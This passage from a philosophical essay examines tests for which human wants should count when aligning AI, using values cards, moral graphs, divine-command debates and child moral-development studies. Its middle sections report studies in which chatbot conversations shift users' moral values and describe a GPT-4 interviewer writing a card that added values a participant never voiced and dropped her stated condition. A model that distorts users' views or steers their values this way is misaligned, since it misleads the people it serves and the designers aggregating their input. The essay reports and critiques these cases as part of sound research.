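The only want that clearly fails this condition is the bare content want in the top row, which is an odd one to exclude. A man who likes a quiet street on the holy day but can't say why still wants something definite, and nobody else can change what it is. A man who wants to obey every command he will ever receive can meet the condition by saying that humility is good. People have been explaining what is good about religious commandments for some three thousand years, so a well-taught believer should have an answer. The condition will therefore tend to remove the wants of people who are shy, tired or unused to talking about themselves, and keep those of people who have had a lot of religious teaching.

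If the interviewer accepts any answer that names something as good, the believer needs to add only one word to pass. If she assesses the answer, she needs her own view about what is good. Suppose he says the day is "holy". If he means only that God has set it apart by a command, he has repeated his first answer. If he means that it has a quality that deserves reverence, he may be wrong because holiness is a real good but this day doesn't have it. That would be like the mistake about seawater, which Anscombe's rule allows. But he may also be wrong because there is no such good as holiness, and then his answer fails. An atheist and a rabbi conducting the same interview would disagree about whether holiness is a good at all, and neither could settle the matter by checking the believer's reasoning.

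"Gratitude" is easier to accept because almost everyone thinks gratitude is good, but accepting it is also a judgement about value.

Anscombe did not expect her requirement to exclude evil wants. To show how questions about reasons come to an end, she describes some Nazis who are trapped and certain to die, near a compound full of Jewish children. One of the Nazis sets up a mortar to kill the children. Asked why, he says that it befits a Nazi to spend his last hour exterminating Jews. Anscombe says this is a desirability characterisation and puts an end to the question "What for?" She chose the example because she thought moral approval has nothing to do with the logic of acting for reasons. She meant the requirement to distinguish wanting something from merely making the noise "I want", so it would be surprising if it could also distinguish a dogmatist from anybody else.

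### Values instead of preferences

Some researchers in AI have tried to ask people for something better than a bare want without having to grade their answers. They start from a complaint about how developers usually teach a chatbot what people care about, which is to collect judgements about which of two responses is better. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values, all published between 2016 and 2024. They found that 79 per cent never said what values are, and that 82 per cent treated preferences as a stand-in for them. (The first figure is approximate, because two readers of the same paper agreed about whether it defined values only about three times in four.)

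Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, explain why preferences are a poor stand-in for values: a preference can also come from an addiction, a fashion or pressure from other people. Someone who puts a career before friendships looks the same in the data whether she is ambitious or afraid of her parents. Economists and philosophers have tried to correct for this, for instance by ignoring choices driven by addiction or asking what people would prefer with full information. But someone has to decide what counts as full information, and a ranking of preferences cannot settle that. Collecting people's statements in ordinary language is not much better, since "Family Values" may be shorthand for a considered position or may only show which side someone is on.

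Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values. If so, a system that learns only the preferences doesn't learn the thinking that produced them, and it will have little to guide it in a new situation.

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) tried an alternative in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* They take their definition of values from the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor: "criteria, used in choice, which are not merely instrumental". If you are choosing a restaurant to catch up with an old friend, you will check that it is open and look for somewhere quiet enough for an intimate conversation. Both are criteria, but only the second expresses a value, because only the second concerns something you cherish.

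A chatbot built on GPT-4 looks for such criteria by interviewing people about what they pay attention to when they choose. If someone offers a slogan or a rule, the chatbot can ask what good thing the rule is meant to make possible, which is almost Anscombe's question. It can also ask for a story from the person's own life, or about someone they admire and what that person would notice. It then writes a "values card" with a title and a short list of things to attend to. Two people who both say they value honesty may hold different values. For example, one card about honesty lists sensations of openness or constriction that show whether the speaker endorses what he is saying, and another lists precise phrasings that prevent misunderstanding.

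The researchers next have GPT-4 write short stories in which a fictional person moves from living by one card to living by another, and they ask participants whether that person has become wiser. One value counts as wiser than another, in a given context, if a person who has learned to choose by it no longer needs the other, perhaps because it makes clear what was important about the other. Where most participants agree that the person has become wiser, the researchers draw an arrow from the less wise card to the wiser one. They call the resulting network a moral graph.

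They rank the cards with PageRank, the method Google first used for web pages. Suppose arrows run from "religious duty" to "shared rest", and from "shared rest" to "care for those who serve us". The last two cards have each won one comparison, so a simple count would tie them. With its usual settings, PageRank gives the three cards scores of 0.18, 0.34 and 0.47, because a win counts for more against a card that has itself won.

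The sample was 500 Americans, representative of the country by age, sex and political affiliation. Each chose one of three questions for a chatbot: one from a Christian girl who is considering an abortion and asks what she should do, one from a parent whose ten-year-old won't do his homework, and one from someone who wants to know what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 used. Half the participants finished within 15 minutes. The interviews produced a card for 97 per cent of them, including people who began with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder". After merging duplicates, the researchers had 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small cycle. About 89 per cent of participants felt the process had represented them well.

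These results are impressive for a topic like abortion. They also seem to offer a way to get past the slogan to something the person really cares about, which the filter depends on. The study includes a full transcript from a religious participant.

### A card called "Religious Adherence"

The woman whose answer about abortion was rated most ideological by the researchers' software said that the girl should do what Jesus would want, and that an abortion would be murder. When the chatbot asked for a story from her own life, she said that as a student, when she was already a Christian, she had once thought she was pregnant, and that she would have had an abortion. She has since changed her mind. When the chatbot asked what stood out to her about that time, she remembered how scared she had been. She said that she now thinks about how others would feel and not only about herself. She added that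 the Bible tells people what to do in just about any circumstance.

The chatbot wrote her a card called "Religious Adherence". It instructs ChatGPT to help users adhere to their religious beliefs and to attend to, among other things, "feelings of loyalty and blessing". She had not mentioned loyalty or blessing. The card omits her remark about other people's feelings, which was probably the best starting point for a value that a non-believer could share.

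So an interview designed to find what lay behind people's rules turned a rule into a want to be faithful. Taylor's definition cannot prevent this, because the interviewee plainly doesn't treat adherence to her religion as a mere means. She also objected to applying the card to non-Christians, because helping a Muslim or a Buddhist keep their faith would violate her own. The chatbot replied that the card was personal to her and would not guide conversations with everyone, although the study aimed to combine people's cards into a guide for a shared system. She refused again, then agreed on condition that it applied "only with fellow Christians". The card printed in the study does not include that condition.

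Other participants then judged a different card, "Faith-anchored personal growth", wiser than hers. This card emphasises conscience and a person's own relationship with their faith. Klingefjord and colleagues see this as a further step away from ideology. Many Protestants would be happy with it, but a Christian who thinks conscience should submit to scripture would say the vote had replaced her doctrine with a more liberal one.

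The researchers report that 89 per cent of people whose card lost such a comparison endorsed the winner ahead of their own. But the question they describe elsewhere in the study was milder. Participants saw their own card between one that others had voted wiser and one that others had voted less wise, and said whether its position was fair. They could say yes without preferring the wiser-rated card to their own.

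### Shared rest on a Wednesday

The believer who wants the shops closed might do better than she did. He would begin with "scripture commands it", and the chatbot might ask when the day of rest last went as it should. He would describe an afternoon when his brother, who drives a delivery van, had no calls to answer and everybody stayed at the table until dark. Asked what he pays attention to on such a day, he would mention whether anyone is watching the clock and whether people who usually serve others are sitting down too. The chatbot would write a card called "Shared rest", and he would say it is exactly right. His neighbour, who wants shop workers to have a day with their children, could accept the same card.

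It would be useful for both of them to know this, but it is not yet clear that the interview has identified what he wanted. One way to check is to offer him everything on the card without the holy day. The council could close every shop on Wednesdays, when the street would be just as quiet and his brother just as free. If he is content with that, he wanted shared rest. If he says that Wednesdays would be pleasant but that Wednesday is not the day, part of what he wanted is missing from the card, perhaps the main part. Most observant people would probably give the second answer.

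Klingefjord and colleagues match one of the cards they collected with the rule "Follow the word of the religious leader". The card instructs a chatbot to help the person find people in their life who have more wisdom and experience and can offer perspective. This is sensible advice, and it may describe what some people like about having a religious leader. But the advice also removes the leader's authority, since a person who asks an elder for perspective can ignore it. A follower who wanted to obey has therefore been given a different want rather than an explanation of his own.

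The believer's "exactly right" doesn't prove that the card fits him, because people may agree to any flattering description of themselves. The 2024 study asked participants whether their cards fitted them, but doesn't report testing whether they would have accepted the wrong card. *AI and My Values* (2026) has a better design for testing this. After chatting with an AI system, people rated responses from several artificial personas without knowing how the researchers had made them. One persona drew on the person's own conversations, another inverted the person's values, and another was random. If the believer had liked "Shared rest" no more than a card written for his opposite, his approval would be very little evidence that the card fits him.

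There is also evidence that talking to a chatbot changes the values it is supposed to bring out. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) randomly assigned 200 adults to discuss a dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini before writing advice about it, or to read a fixed AI-written response to the same dilemma. Since everyone saw AI-written text, the comparison isolates the effect of the conversation, which temporarily moved people's priorities towards a more personal focus. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports effects that persisted. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) used one chatbot built to favour duties and another built to favour good consequences, and found that they changed the moral inclinations of the people who talked to them. None of these experiments tested the 2024 interview, whose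 chatbot asks questions and doesn't give advice. But its questions are not neutral. It told the woman in the transcript what she seemed to value or attend to before asking most of them, and it did not ask whether its account was accurate until it showed her the finished card.

Edelman and colleagues acknowledge the danger in other people's methods. They write that after a long conversation with an AI system, it is hard to tell preferences users would have reported themselves from suggestions they merely accepted. They propose "thick models of value", which restrict what can count as a value. A system might require a value to be part of living well and not just a means to it, or to have come from grappling with real moral situations, or to correct an error in the value it replaces. They compare such restrictions to a grammar, which limits how people can put a sentence together but leaves them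 free to say what they like. They concede that the approach is still mostly theoretical, with few implementations. Their main worked example is the 2024 study, which their lead author also worked on.

The comparison with grammar is apt, but it also shows the difficulty, because "I cherish obedience" is grammatical. To exclude it, the designers would have to say that obedience is no part of living well, which is a judgement about the content of a value. The moral graph leaves that judgement to the participants, so the result depends on who participates. GPT-4 could easily write a story about a man who kept the holy day because he enjoyed the rest, then realised that he had been thinking only of his own comfort and should keep it for God. In a devout town, most readers might well say that he had become wiser, and the arrow would run from "shared rest" to "religious duty". Klingefjord and colleagues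 say that they don't know how their method would work in countries such as Nigeria or the United Arab Emirates. They also warn that GPT-4's leanings may affect which stories sound convincing.

*Positive Alignment* distinguishes guidance that people have authorised from goals that somebody else defines for them. By that standard, the believer should be free to add "Shared rest" to what he wants, and a council looking for a compromise would have good reason to ask him about it. But if a procedure counts the card and discards his want for the holy day, it has counted what a chatbot made of him, and he might not recognise the result a month later. (Someone who sets out to mislead the chatbot raises a separate problem, and the 2024 study considered only well-meaning participants.)

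### "Because he is my son"

Wants meet the condition most easily when their objects have an obvious good or bad feature. A person who hates cruelty can say that it hurts. The cellist can say that the suite is beautiful. She can't prove this to a listener who hears only scraping, but she can meet the condition without proof.

This requirement is harder to meet for wants that attach a person to something in particular. There is nothing especially good about carp, and many of the people who eat it at Christmas don't much like it. The man who plants roses on his friend's grave, as he promised, can say that keeping one's word is good, but that reason leaves out the friend and would apply equally to a promise to his bank.

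Love of one's child fares worst under this requirement. Steven Pinker, usually a defender of reason, asks in *Pinker on the power of irrationality* whether he needs a rational argument to cherish his children. A mother who tried to give one might say that her son is funny and kind. But the boy next door may be funnier and kinder, and she would not want to exchange them. If her son became sullen and cruel, she would be miserable but would go on loving him. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt wrote in *The Reasons of Love* (2004) that his children were so valuable to him because he loved them, and that he had not come to love them by noticing their value. If Frankfurt is right, a mother who answers the interviewer's question by listing her son's merits misdescribes her love, while one who answers "nothing in particular, I just love him" fails the test despite describing hers correctly.

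The chatbot's question suits her better than Anscombe's. She may not know what is good about her son, but she knows what she pays attention to: whether he has eaten, and whether he is quiet in the way that means something went wrong at school. The interview would easily give her a card. But the researchers merge cards that direct attention to the same things, so she would share hers with thousands of other parents. A shared card is fine for a chatbot that has to advise all of them, but it leaves out the main thing she wants, which is for this boy to be all right.

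She could also say "because he is my son". Niko Kolodny argued in "Love as Valuing a Relationship" (2003) that this is a real reason, and that the relationship justifies love, rather than the qualities of the person loved. It is probably her best answer, and a filter that rejected it would be a bad one. But it includes nothing about the boy that would make a stranger want him, and the interviewer has to accept it without asking for more. The believer may then give the same kind of reason, that he keeps the day because it is his people's day, and a party member may say that he follows the leader because the leader is his.

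## Asking whether the want would survive a different command

The party member who says "because he is my leader" would probably want the opposite if the leader had said the opposite, whereas no announcement by anybody would have made the mother who says "because he is my son" love the boy next door instead. The filter could separate these similar-sounding reasons by adding a condition about commands. It would reject any authority-dependent want, meaning one that would disappear or reverse if the authority had commanded otherwise.

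The interviewer can ask the believer whether he would still want the shops closed if scripture had never mentioned the day, and whether he would still want them closed if scripture had ordered them to open. A believer may answer these questions differently. For example, he may be sure that he would object to theft without a commandment against it, but unsure what he would think if God had told people to steal.

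### The Euthyphro question and the stone tablet

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, a man who is prosecuting his own father is certain that doing so is pious, and he defines piety as what all the gods love. Socrates asks whether the gods love pious acts because they are pious, or whether the acts are pious because the gods love them. In the first case, the gods have recognised something that people could care about without them. In the second, the gods could have loved other acts, and those would have been pious instead. Divine command theory is the view that God's commands make acts right or wrong. Its awkward consequence, as Reinecke and Solomon point out in *Children Deny that God Could Change Morality* (2023), is that God could have made it right to kill someone for no reason.

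Socrates asked what makes an act pious, but the filter depends on why a person wants something, and a believer may answer these two questions differently. He may think that only God's command makes the day of rest holy, yet love the day so much that he would keep it whatever God said. Or he may think that God commands rest because it is good for people, yet want to rest only because God told him to.

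Yudkowsky's *The Moral Void* (2008) moves the question from what is right to what people would do. Yudkowsky imagines that morality is written on a stone tablet in the fabric of the universe, and that the tablet reads "Pain Is Good". He asks what you would have wished to find there instead, and suggests that you might simply act on that. He also considers a universe with no morality. He expects that people would still drag a child off a railway track, but that nobody would bother to maximise the number of their descendants, which some people think evolution makes our duty. Unlike the interest in descendants, the wish to save the child doesn't depend on the tablet.

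One reader replied that he would follow the tablet. He intuits that pain is bad, but he would conclude that this intuition was mistaken, like others he has had to give up. He added that if he could write his own tablet, so could a psychopath. The thought experiment shows that this reader would defer, but it gives him no reason to stop. Yudkowsky sympathises with a believer who defies what he takes to be God's will in order to rescue a slave.

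### Stealing if God had said nothing

Psychologists have asked religious children whether an act would be all right if their religion had no rule about it, and whether it would be all right if their religion commanded it. They adapted a method that Elliot Turiel developed in the 1970s, which is described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*. A researcher tells a child about somebody who pushes a classmate off a swing, or who comes to school in pyjamas, and asks whether this would be all right if the school had no rule against it. By the age of four, most children say that wearing pyjamas would be all right but that pushing would still be wrong.

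Nucci and Turiel (1993), in *God's Word, Religious Rules*, made God the authority instead of the school. They asked 64 Amish-Mennonite children aged 10 to 16 about four moral and seven non-moral rules of their religion. The children were asked whether religious authorities could change each rule, whether it applied to people outside the religion, and whether it mattered if God had said anything about the act. Another 64 children, from Dutch Reform Calvinist families, were asked whether a command from God could make a harmful act right. A second study used the same basic design with 64 Conservative and 32 Orthodox Jewish children. The children thought that moral wrongs were wrong for outsiders too, and would be wrong even if God had never mentioned them, but they did not think this about breaking the non-moral rules.

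This evidence suggests that, without a rule in scripture, a religious child would still object to stealing but would often no longer want to keep the holy day. Maimonides distinguished theft from ritual prohibitions in much the same way.

Moral objections can still draw heavily on religion. In *Religion, Ethics and the Implications for Moral Education*, Kunzman (2003) re-examined the interviews as Nucci later presented them in a book. Over 90 per cent of the children thought moral offences wrong even for people whose religion had no rule against them. But only 40 per cent of the Mennonite children's justifications, and 75 per cent of the Jewish children's, appealed to harm or injustice. Sam, an 11-year-old Mennonite, repeatedly said that stealing is wrong because God forbade it to everybody, but he also said it would not be okay if God had said nothing. Kunzman infers that Sam has some other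 objection to stealing, but does not infer that this objection would prevail if it conflicted with God's word.

It is no objection to a want that the person has two reasons for it. The philosopher Robert Adams, whom Kunzman quotes, describes a "theonomous" person, who keeps moral principles partly out of love for God but also prizes them for their own sakes. A reasonable test should let this person through, but it would still have to settle how much of a want must remain once the command is gone. The man who values closed shops at 1 in themselves, and at another 9 if God commands them, would be left with only the 1 if God were silent. His liking for the day would pass the test, but his vote to close the shops would not, because he values open shops at 3.

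Some religious rules seem immoral by secular standards, and people may want them followed mainly because they are commanded. *The Role of Religion in the Domain Theory of Moral Development*, a 1997 dissertation at Yeshiva University, asked 51 Orthodox Jewish adolescents about two such rules, along with two ordinary moral rules and two ritual ones. Where the conflict with secular morality was clear, most of them thought that the rule applied only to followers of the religion and that it would be immoral for anyone else to act the same way. If they want people to follow such a rule, they want something that by their own account would be wrong without the religion, and wants like these are the most important ones for a filter against borrowed wants to catch.

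The interviewer also has to say which authority she means. Orthodox children in Nucci and Turiel's study thought that several ritual rules were beyond any religious authority's power to change, but that outsiders were free to ignore them. These children would not have believed a rabbi who announced that pork was now permitted, but they might eat it if God had never forbidden it.

A doctrine can also pass this test as a claim about harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes orthodox Hindus in the Indian city of Bhubaneswar who thought it seriously wrong for a widow to eat fish two or three times a week. They believed fish would stimulate her sexual appetite, and that if she then had sex, she would offend her dead husband's spirit and suffer greatly. Someone who wants her to avoid fish so that she doesn't suffer isn't relying on a command, so the want would survive a different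 command. They would lose it if they discovered that fish has no such effect.

### Whether God could make it right

Reinecke and Solomon interviewed 129 American children aged 4 to 9 by video. Each child heard six short stories about two people who disagreed, and chose which person to agree with. Some disagreements were about widely shared morality, such as whether it is okay to stomp on someone's foot really hard. Others were about contested questions, such as stealing food for a hungry person, or about physical facts, such as whether germs are smaller than houses. The child then said whether God could make the opposite true, and how sure they were. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (very sure that God couldn't) to 8 (very sure that God could).

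On average, children of all ages denied that God could change widely shared morality. But the 4- to 6-year-olds gave much the same answer about germs, so perhaps they thought that nothing they were sure of could be different. The older children are better evidence. Their average was near the middle of the scale for physical facts, such as whether God could make germs bigger than houses, and not reliably below the middle for contested morality. But it was well below the middle for widely shared morality, such as whether God could make stomping okay.

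Some children may have taken "could God" to mean "would God". A child who thinks God is kind might deny that God could make stomping okay because God would never want to. Reinecke and Solomon doubt this, partly because older children, who have heard more about God's goodness, answered the moral questions much as younger ones did. But the researchers did not ask the children for their reasons, which would have been the obvious way to find out.

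Many adults say that morality rests on God's word. Piazza and Landy (2013), in *Lean not on your own understanding*, asked 290 Americans to rate twenty statements from 1 to 9, such as "Acts that are immoral are immoral because God forbids them". People who agreed more strongly were less willing to permit acts such as lying or killing when the good outweighed the harm (a correlation of −0.48). The same pattern appeared in a second study, with 211 people and eleven concrete dilemmas. In the first study, people who said they were more religious were also stricter about thirteen of fourteen acts, with a correlation of 0.50 for abortion but only 0.13 for breaking promises. There was no reliable difference for torture. Religion seems to add most strictness where churches have a distinctive teaching, and little where almost everybody already objects.

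Someone who thinks that God recognises an independent moral truth can agree with one of the statements on Piazza and Landy's scale, "I trust that God understands what is morally right better than I do". The scale therefore doesn't measure how many people's morals would change if God's commands did. It combines two views that Socrates' question separates, that God's commands make things right and that God recognises what is already right. Piazza and Landy treat all twenty statements as measuring one attitude because people who accept some of them tend to accept the rest, which suggests that many believers have never had to choose between the two views. Reinecke and Horne describe a similar tension in *People's (inconsistent) attitudes about foundational moral beliefs*. The idea that morality depends on God is widespread, yet across several studies people thought it impossible for a basic moral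 wrong ever to be right.

Religious groups also differ in which norms they treat as moral. Levine, Rottman and colleagues (2021), in *Religious Affiliation and Conceptions of the Moral Domain*, gave about fifty people from each of several groups a list of fifty norms and asked whether they judged each one morally or in some other way. Secular and Jewish participants treated the same eight norms as moral, nearly all about harm, fairness or rights. Mormons added seven of their own religion's norms, and Muslims counted nine of the ten Muslim norms on the list as moral. Hindus showed no clear division between moral and other norms. The researchers didn't ask what would happen if the commands changed, but their results are a reason not to assume that everyone separates theft from ritual as the Mennonite and Jewish children did.

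Whether people reason from religion can also vary by issue within a single group. *The relationship between religious rules and the moral judgments*, a study of 98 Turkish Muslim students, found that the more religious half relied mostly on justice and rights when reasoning about forced marriage and polygamy, but mostly on religion when reasoning about homosexuality. An interviewer would have to ask about each want separately, because a person's general view of God would not predict the answers.

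### Joshua and General Lin

The children who denied that God could make stomping okay were answering an abstract question. In 1966 the Israeli psychologist Georges Tamarin used a story his subjects knew from the Bible. He told 1,066 schoolchildren aged 8 to 14 how Joshua's army took Jericho, killed everyone in it, young and old, and burned the city, then asked them whether Joshua and the Israelites had acted rightly. Another 168 children heard the same story about a "General Lin" in a Chinese kingdom 3,000 years ago. *The Moral Void* reports the results.

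| Story | Approved | Partly disapproved | Totally disapproved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Joshua at Jericho | 66% | 8% | 26% |
| General Lin | 7% | 18% | 75% |

Yudkowsky concludes that a book can switch off people's morality if they think God wrote it. The difference is large, but the two stories differed in more than their source. One was about a hero of the children's own people, and the other was about a foreigner. According to an account of Tamarin's career on the news site Mondoweiss (2015), General Lin was also following the orders of a "war-god", so the second story still included a divine command. The same account says that Tamarin was studying chauvinism, and gives slightly different figures for Joshua, of 60, 20 and 20 per cent.

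Tamarin would have needed two more stories to separate the explanations, one in which Joshua attacks Jericho on his own initiative and one in which the children's own God sends General Lin. A child who approves of Joshua because the Israelites are his own people would approve even without a command. His approval would pass the test for authority-dependence, but that would not make it more admirable.

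The same child could easily give the answers that Tamarin found and those that Reinecke and Solomon found, though the two sets of results look hard to reconcile. She can hold that God could never make a wrong act right, and also that the killing at Jericho was not wrong, since God ordered it and must have had a reason. She could excuse every massacre in the book this way and still keep her general principle. The playground examples in most of this research may therefore make people look more independent than they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that two studies using adult examples, such as whipping and slavery, found much less tidy results, though other researchers dispute the methods.

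### The four answers under a different history

The believer already had his wants when scholars told him that a copyist had garbled the verse, so if he simply wanted shops closed, he went on wanting that. In the test for authority-dependence, we instead imagine a different past. If scripture had never mentioned the day, his parents would have opened their shop on it, and he would probably never have come to love the quiet.

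| What he wants for its own sake | If scripture had never mentioned the day | If scripture had ordered shops to open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shops closed on this day | Probably would not want it | Might want them open |
| To do whatever scripture commands | Would still want to obey | Would still want to obey |
| To be a faithful person | Would want to be faithful in other ways | Would want to be faithful, perhaps by opening |
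| To show his love for God | Would show it in other ways | Would show it, perhaps by opening |

The want for closed shops is likely to fail the test, but the want to obey scripture passes easily. Let *c* be the command, which could be "close", "open" or nothing at all, and let *W*(*c*) be what a person would then want for its own sake. A want is authority-dependent if it belongs to *W*(*c*) for the actual command but not for some other one. The want to do whatever scripture commands belongs to *W*(*c*) for every *c*, so the test accepts it, even though a person with that want would want the shops open if scripture commanded it.

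Any want that depends on an authority can be restated so that it passes this test. Suppose a man would want the shops closed if scripture required them to close, open if it required them to open, and wouldn't care if it required neither. He can describe this as a single want, to have the shops follow any rule scripture sets, which stays the same whatever the command is.

The interviewer might test the obedient man's vote instead of his terminal want. The vote fails, because he would have voted the other way under a different command. But so does the wish of a patient who takes a pill on her doctor's advice, since she would have refused it if the doctor had warned her against it. For her wish to pass, the interviewer has to keep the medical facts fixed and ask whether she would still want the pill if it worked just as well but the doctor had advised against it. A patient who cares about her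 health and knows the facts will say yes.

It is less clear what to keep fixed for the believer. If he thinks God commands the day because rest is good for people, he can say that he would want rest even without the command, as long as it was just as good for them. If he thinks the command is the only reason to observe the day, nothing is left to keep fixed, and his vote fails the test. This version of the test sorts believers by their answer to Socrates' question. If Piazza and Landy's participants are typical, many believers have no settled answer.

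### Wanting to obey without an order to obey

The interviewer could also ask the obedient man whether he would want to obey scripture if it had never told him to. Some people can answer such a question. A soldier who admires his captain may want to follow him even though the captain has never demanded it, and his want would pass the test.

Suppose the believer says no, and explains that he obeys because scripture commands obedience. When the interviewer asks why he follows that command, he can only say that he wants to obey, which makes his explanation circular. His want must therefore come from something other than the command, such as fear, his upbringing or admiration for people who obeyed. The interviewer is then asking how he acquired the want, and no longer whether it would survive a different command.

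A reversed command makes even less sense. If the command in scripture had been never to obey scripture, obeying it would have meant disobeying it, and vice versa. He cannot say what he would have done, because nothing he could do would count as obeying such an order.

Many believers can't say what they would want under an ordinary reversal either. Nucci's interviewer asked 17-year-old Faith whether killing would be all right if God were a different kind of God who commanded it. She answered, "That changes the whole thing. So, I don't know." Kunzman thinks she was right to be puzzled, because God is by definition perfectly good in Judaism, Christianity and Islam, so the interviewer was asking her to imagine that her God did not exist. Adams (1979), in *Divine Command Metaethics Modified*, similarly identifies wrongness with what is contrary to the commands of a loving God, who would not demand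 cruelty for its own sake. Callahan (2021), in *Could God Love Cruelty?*, argues that logic alone puts some limits on the moralities God could have willed.

If such a command is impossible, the question also has a technical defect. Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed the standard theory of "if" sentences about unreal situations, on which a sentence with an impossible "if" clause is always true. Both "If God had commanded cruelty, I would have wanted it" and "If God had commanded cruelty, I would not have wanted it" would then be true. Other theories avoid this result, but the interviewer would need to choose one before she could mark Faith's answer.

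Some religious commands have actually changed, and these cases give better evidence than a hypothetical. In 1890 the president of the Mormon church, Wilford Woodruff, advised members to stop contracting plural marriages, which the church had taught as a divine principle. Most members accepted the change, but some broke away and continued the practice. Either the dissenters still wanted plural marriage without the command, or they thought Woodruff had no right to withdraw it. The majority's motives are also unclear, because the United States government had been jailing polygamists and seizing church property.

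### Roses, carp and Bach

Two of the five wants that a good filter keeps do well on this test. The mother would love her son whatever anyone had commanded, and the research on children suggests that hatred of cruelty is just as independent of commands.

The wish to keep a promise to a dead friend fails this test. The man plants roses on her grave because she asked for them. If she had asked for lilies, he would plant lilies, and if she had asked for nothing, he would probably plant nothing. The family's wish to eat carp on Christmas Eve fails too, since they would be eating goose if the grandmother had insisted on it. The cellist may also fail. Suppose she first listened to Bach because a teacher told her to keep at it until she liked it. If he had told her Bach was only for mathematicians, she might never have opened the score.

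Instead of asking about the past, the interviewer could ask what would happen if the instruction changed tomorrow. If the old teacher telephoned to say that he had been wrong about Bach, the cellist would go on playing. If a cousin proved that the grandmother had never liked carp, the family would still eat it every Christmas. This version also keeps the want of a convert who has come to love the holy day for itself, since wants can outlast the beliefs behind them. But it still passes the want to obey, which would be just as strong under a new order. It also still risks excluding the want to keep a promise, because the friend who promised roses might well stop bringing them after finding a letter in which the dead woman hoped that nobody would fuss over her grave.

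The man with the roses may seem to have bound himself, whereas the believer only received an order. A filter could use this difference between a promise and a command to exempt wants that began with a freely given promise. But it would then also have to exempt wants that began with a nun's vow of obedience or a recruit's oath to his leader, which are promises to do whatever someone else decides.

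### An order that somebody would refuse

A more promising difference between the roses and the oath is whether the want behind each has limits. The man would not have poisoned a neighbour's dog if his friend had asked, because he cares about other things besides keeping his word. So instead of asking whether a want would change with the command, the interviewer could ask whether the authority could command anything the person would refuse. This is close to Yudkowsky's question about the tablet. It accepts the promise, the carp and the cellist's Bach, and rejects the want to obey without limit, which every earlier version accepted. It also rejects the reader who would have accepted "Pain Is Good".

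Faith's difficulty returns in a milder form when a believer says that he would refuse nothing God commanded, because God would never command anything vicious. The interviewer can then ask about the people who report God's commands, since no one has to think them perfect. If the elders announced that God wanted the town's unbelievers dead, would he conclude that the elders were mistaken? Immanuel Kant thought that Abraham should have reasoned this way when a voice told him to sacrifice his son. In *The Conflict of the Faculties* (1798), Kant wrote that Abraham could be certain that he ought not to kill the boy, but never that the voice was God's.

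The question is a clear improvement, but it excludes a serious religious position as well as the followers of a cult. Many Jews, Christians and Muslims honour Abraham precisely for his willingness to obey, and some of them would give his answer after a lifetime of careful thought. Tamarin's pupils also give reason to doubt that the question excludes everyone it should. People who sincerely say that they would refuse to kill the innocent may approve of the killing when a familiar hero does it and they are given a reason.

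People whose limits are of the wrong kind can also pass the test. A follower who would carry out any order except one to make peace with the unbelievers passes, because he has named an order he would refuse. To exclude him, the interviewer would have to specify which orders a decent person refuses. Most people could agree with her that an order to kill children is one of them, but she would then be judging what he is willing to do rather than whether his wants depend on a command.

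## Conditions on how a want was formed and whether its owner endorses it

The follower who would obey any order except one to make peace may have learned this as a boy, from adults who hit him when he spoke kindly of outsiders. He may also be glad he learned it. The filter could take either fact into account. A condition on history would exclude wants that came from indoctrination, threats or a lack of alternatives. A condition on endorsement would count a want only if its owner wants to have it. Philosophers developed both ideas to explain autonomy, which they usually understand as acting on one's own motives. According to *Autonomy and History* (2014), many of them think a desire is autonomous only if it has the right sort of history.

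### The fox and the grapes

In the fable, a hungry fox cannot reach some ripe grapes and decides they are sour. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) uses the fox to raise a problem for utilitarians, who judge a social arrangement by how well it satisfies people's wants. By that standard, keeping the fox away from the grapes does him no harm, because he doesn't want them. But he thinks they are sour only because he can't have them, so his indifference hardly justifies keeping him away. Elster calls such a preference, which has adjusted to what is available, an adaptive preference.

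On Elster's account, the adjustment is unconscious. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that wanting something out of reach is uncomfortable, and giving up the want relieves the discomfort. A fox who tasted the grapes and disliked them would instead have stopped wanting them because of what he learned. People can also lower their hopes deliberately. Elster begins his chapter with the Alcoholics Anonymous prayer for the serenity to accept what one cannot change, and people who say it sincerely know they are trying to do this.

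The fox in the fable has a false belief about the grapes, so telling him the truth might bring back his appetite. A fox who simply stopped liking grapes would have made no mistake about them. The preface to the 2016 edition of *Sour Grapes* reports Elster's view that this second fox would still have been better off with the grapes. It adds that if people's wants adapted to everything, any arrangement would satisfy them, so their wants would give no basis for choosing between arrangements.

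A woman whose church ordains only men may say that she has never wanted to preach. She may have seen how her minister spends his week and know she would hate it, or she may have wanted to preach until she was nine, when somebody laughed at the idea. She might give the same reasons in both cases, so the filter can distinguish them only by using facts about her past. Elster's idea fits this kind of resignation better than it fits zeal, though, because a man who wants his neighbours shunned is not settling for the best he can get.

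### Learning where a want came from

The philosopher John Christman proposed in 1991 that people should judge the history of their own desires. In *History and Personal Autonomy*, Mele (1993) quotes his three requirements, which amount to the following.

1. The person did not resist the development of the desire while paying attention to it, or would not have resisted if they had paid attention.
2. The lack of resistance did not come about under the influence of anything that inhibits self-reflection.
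3. The reflection is at least minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

Suppose the cellist had a teacher who rapped her knuckles. She would probably have resisted if she had understood what he was doing, so she may fail the first requirement even though she now loves to play. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* describes a later version of Christman's test, in which a desire fails if a person who reflected on how it arose would feel alienated from it, meaning that they would judge it badly or recoil from it. The cellist can pass this version because she can hate her teacher's methods without feeling alienated from her desire to play.

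The believer is likely to pass Christman's test as well. If an interviewer tells him that he loves the holy day because his parents took him to services as a baby and gave him sweet bread afterwards, he will probably be grateful to God for his upbringing. Brandt's repeated exposure to the facts might at least weaken the desire, whereas Christman's test accepts the person's own judgement of it.

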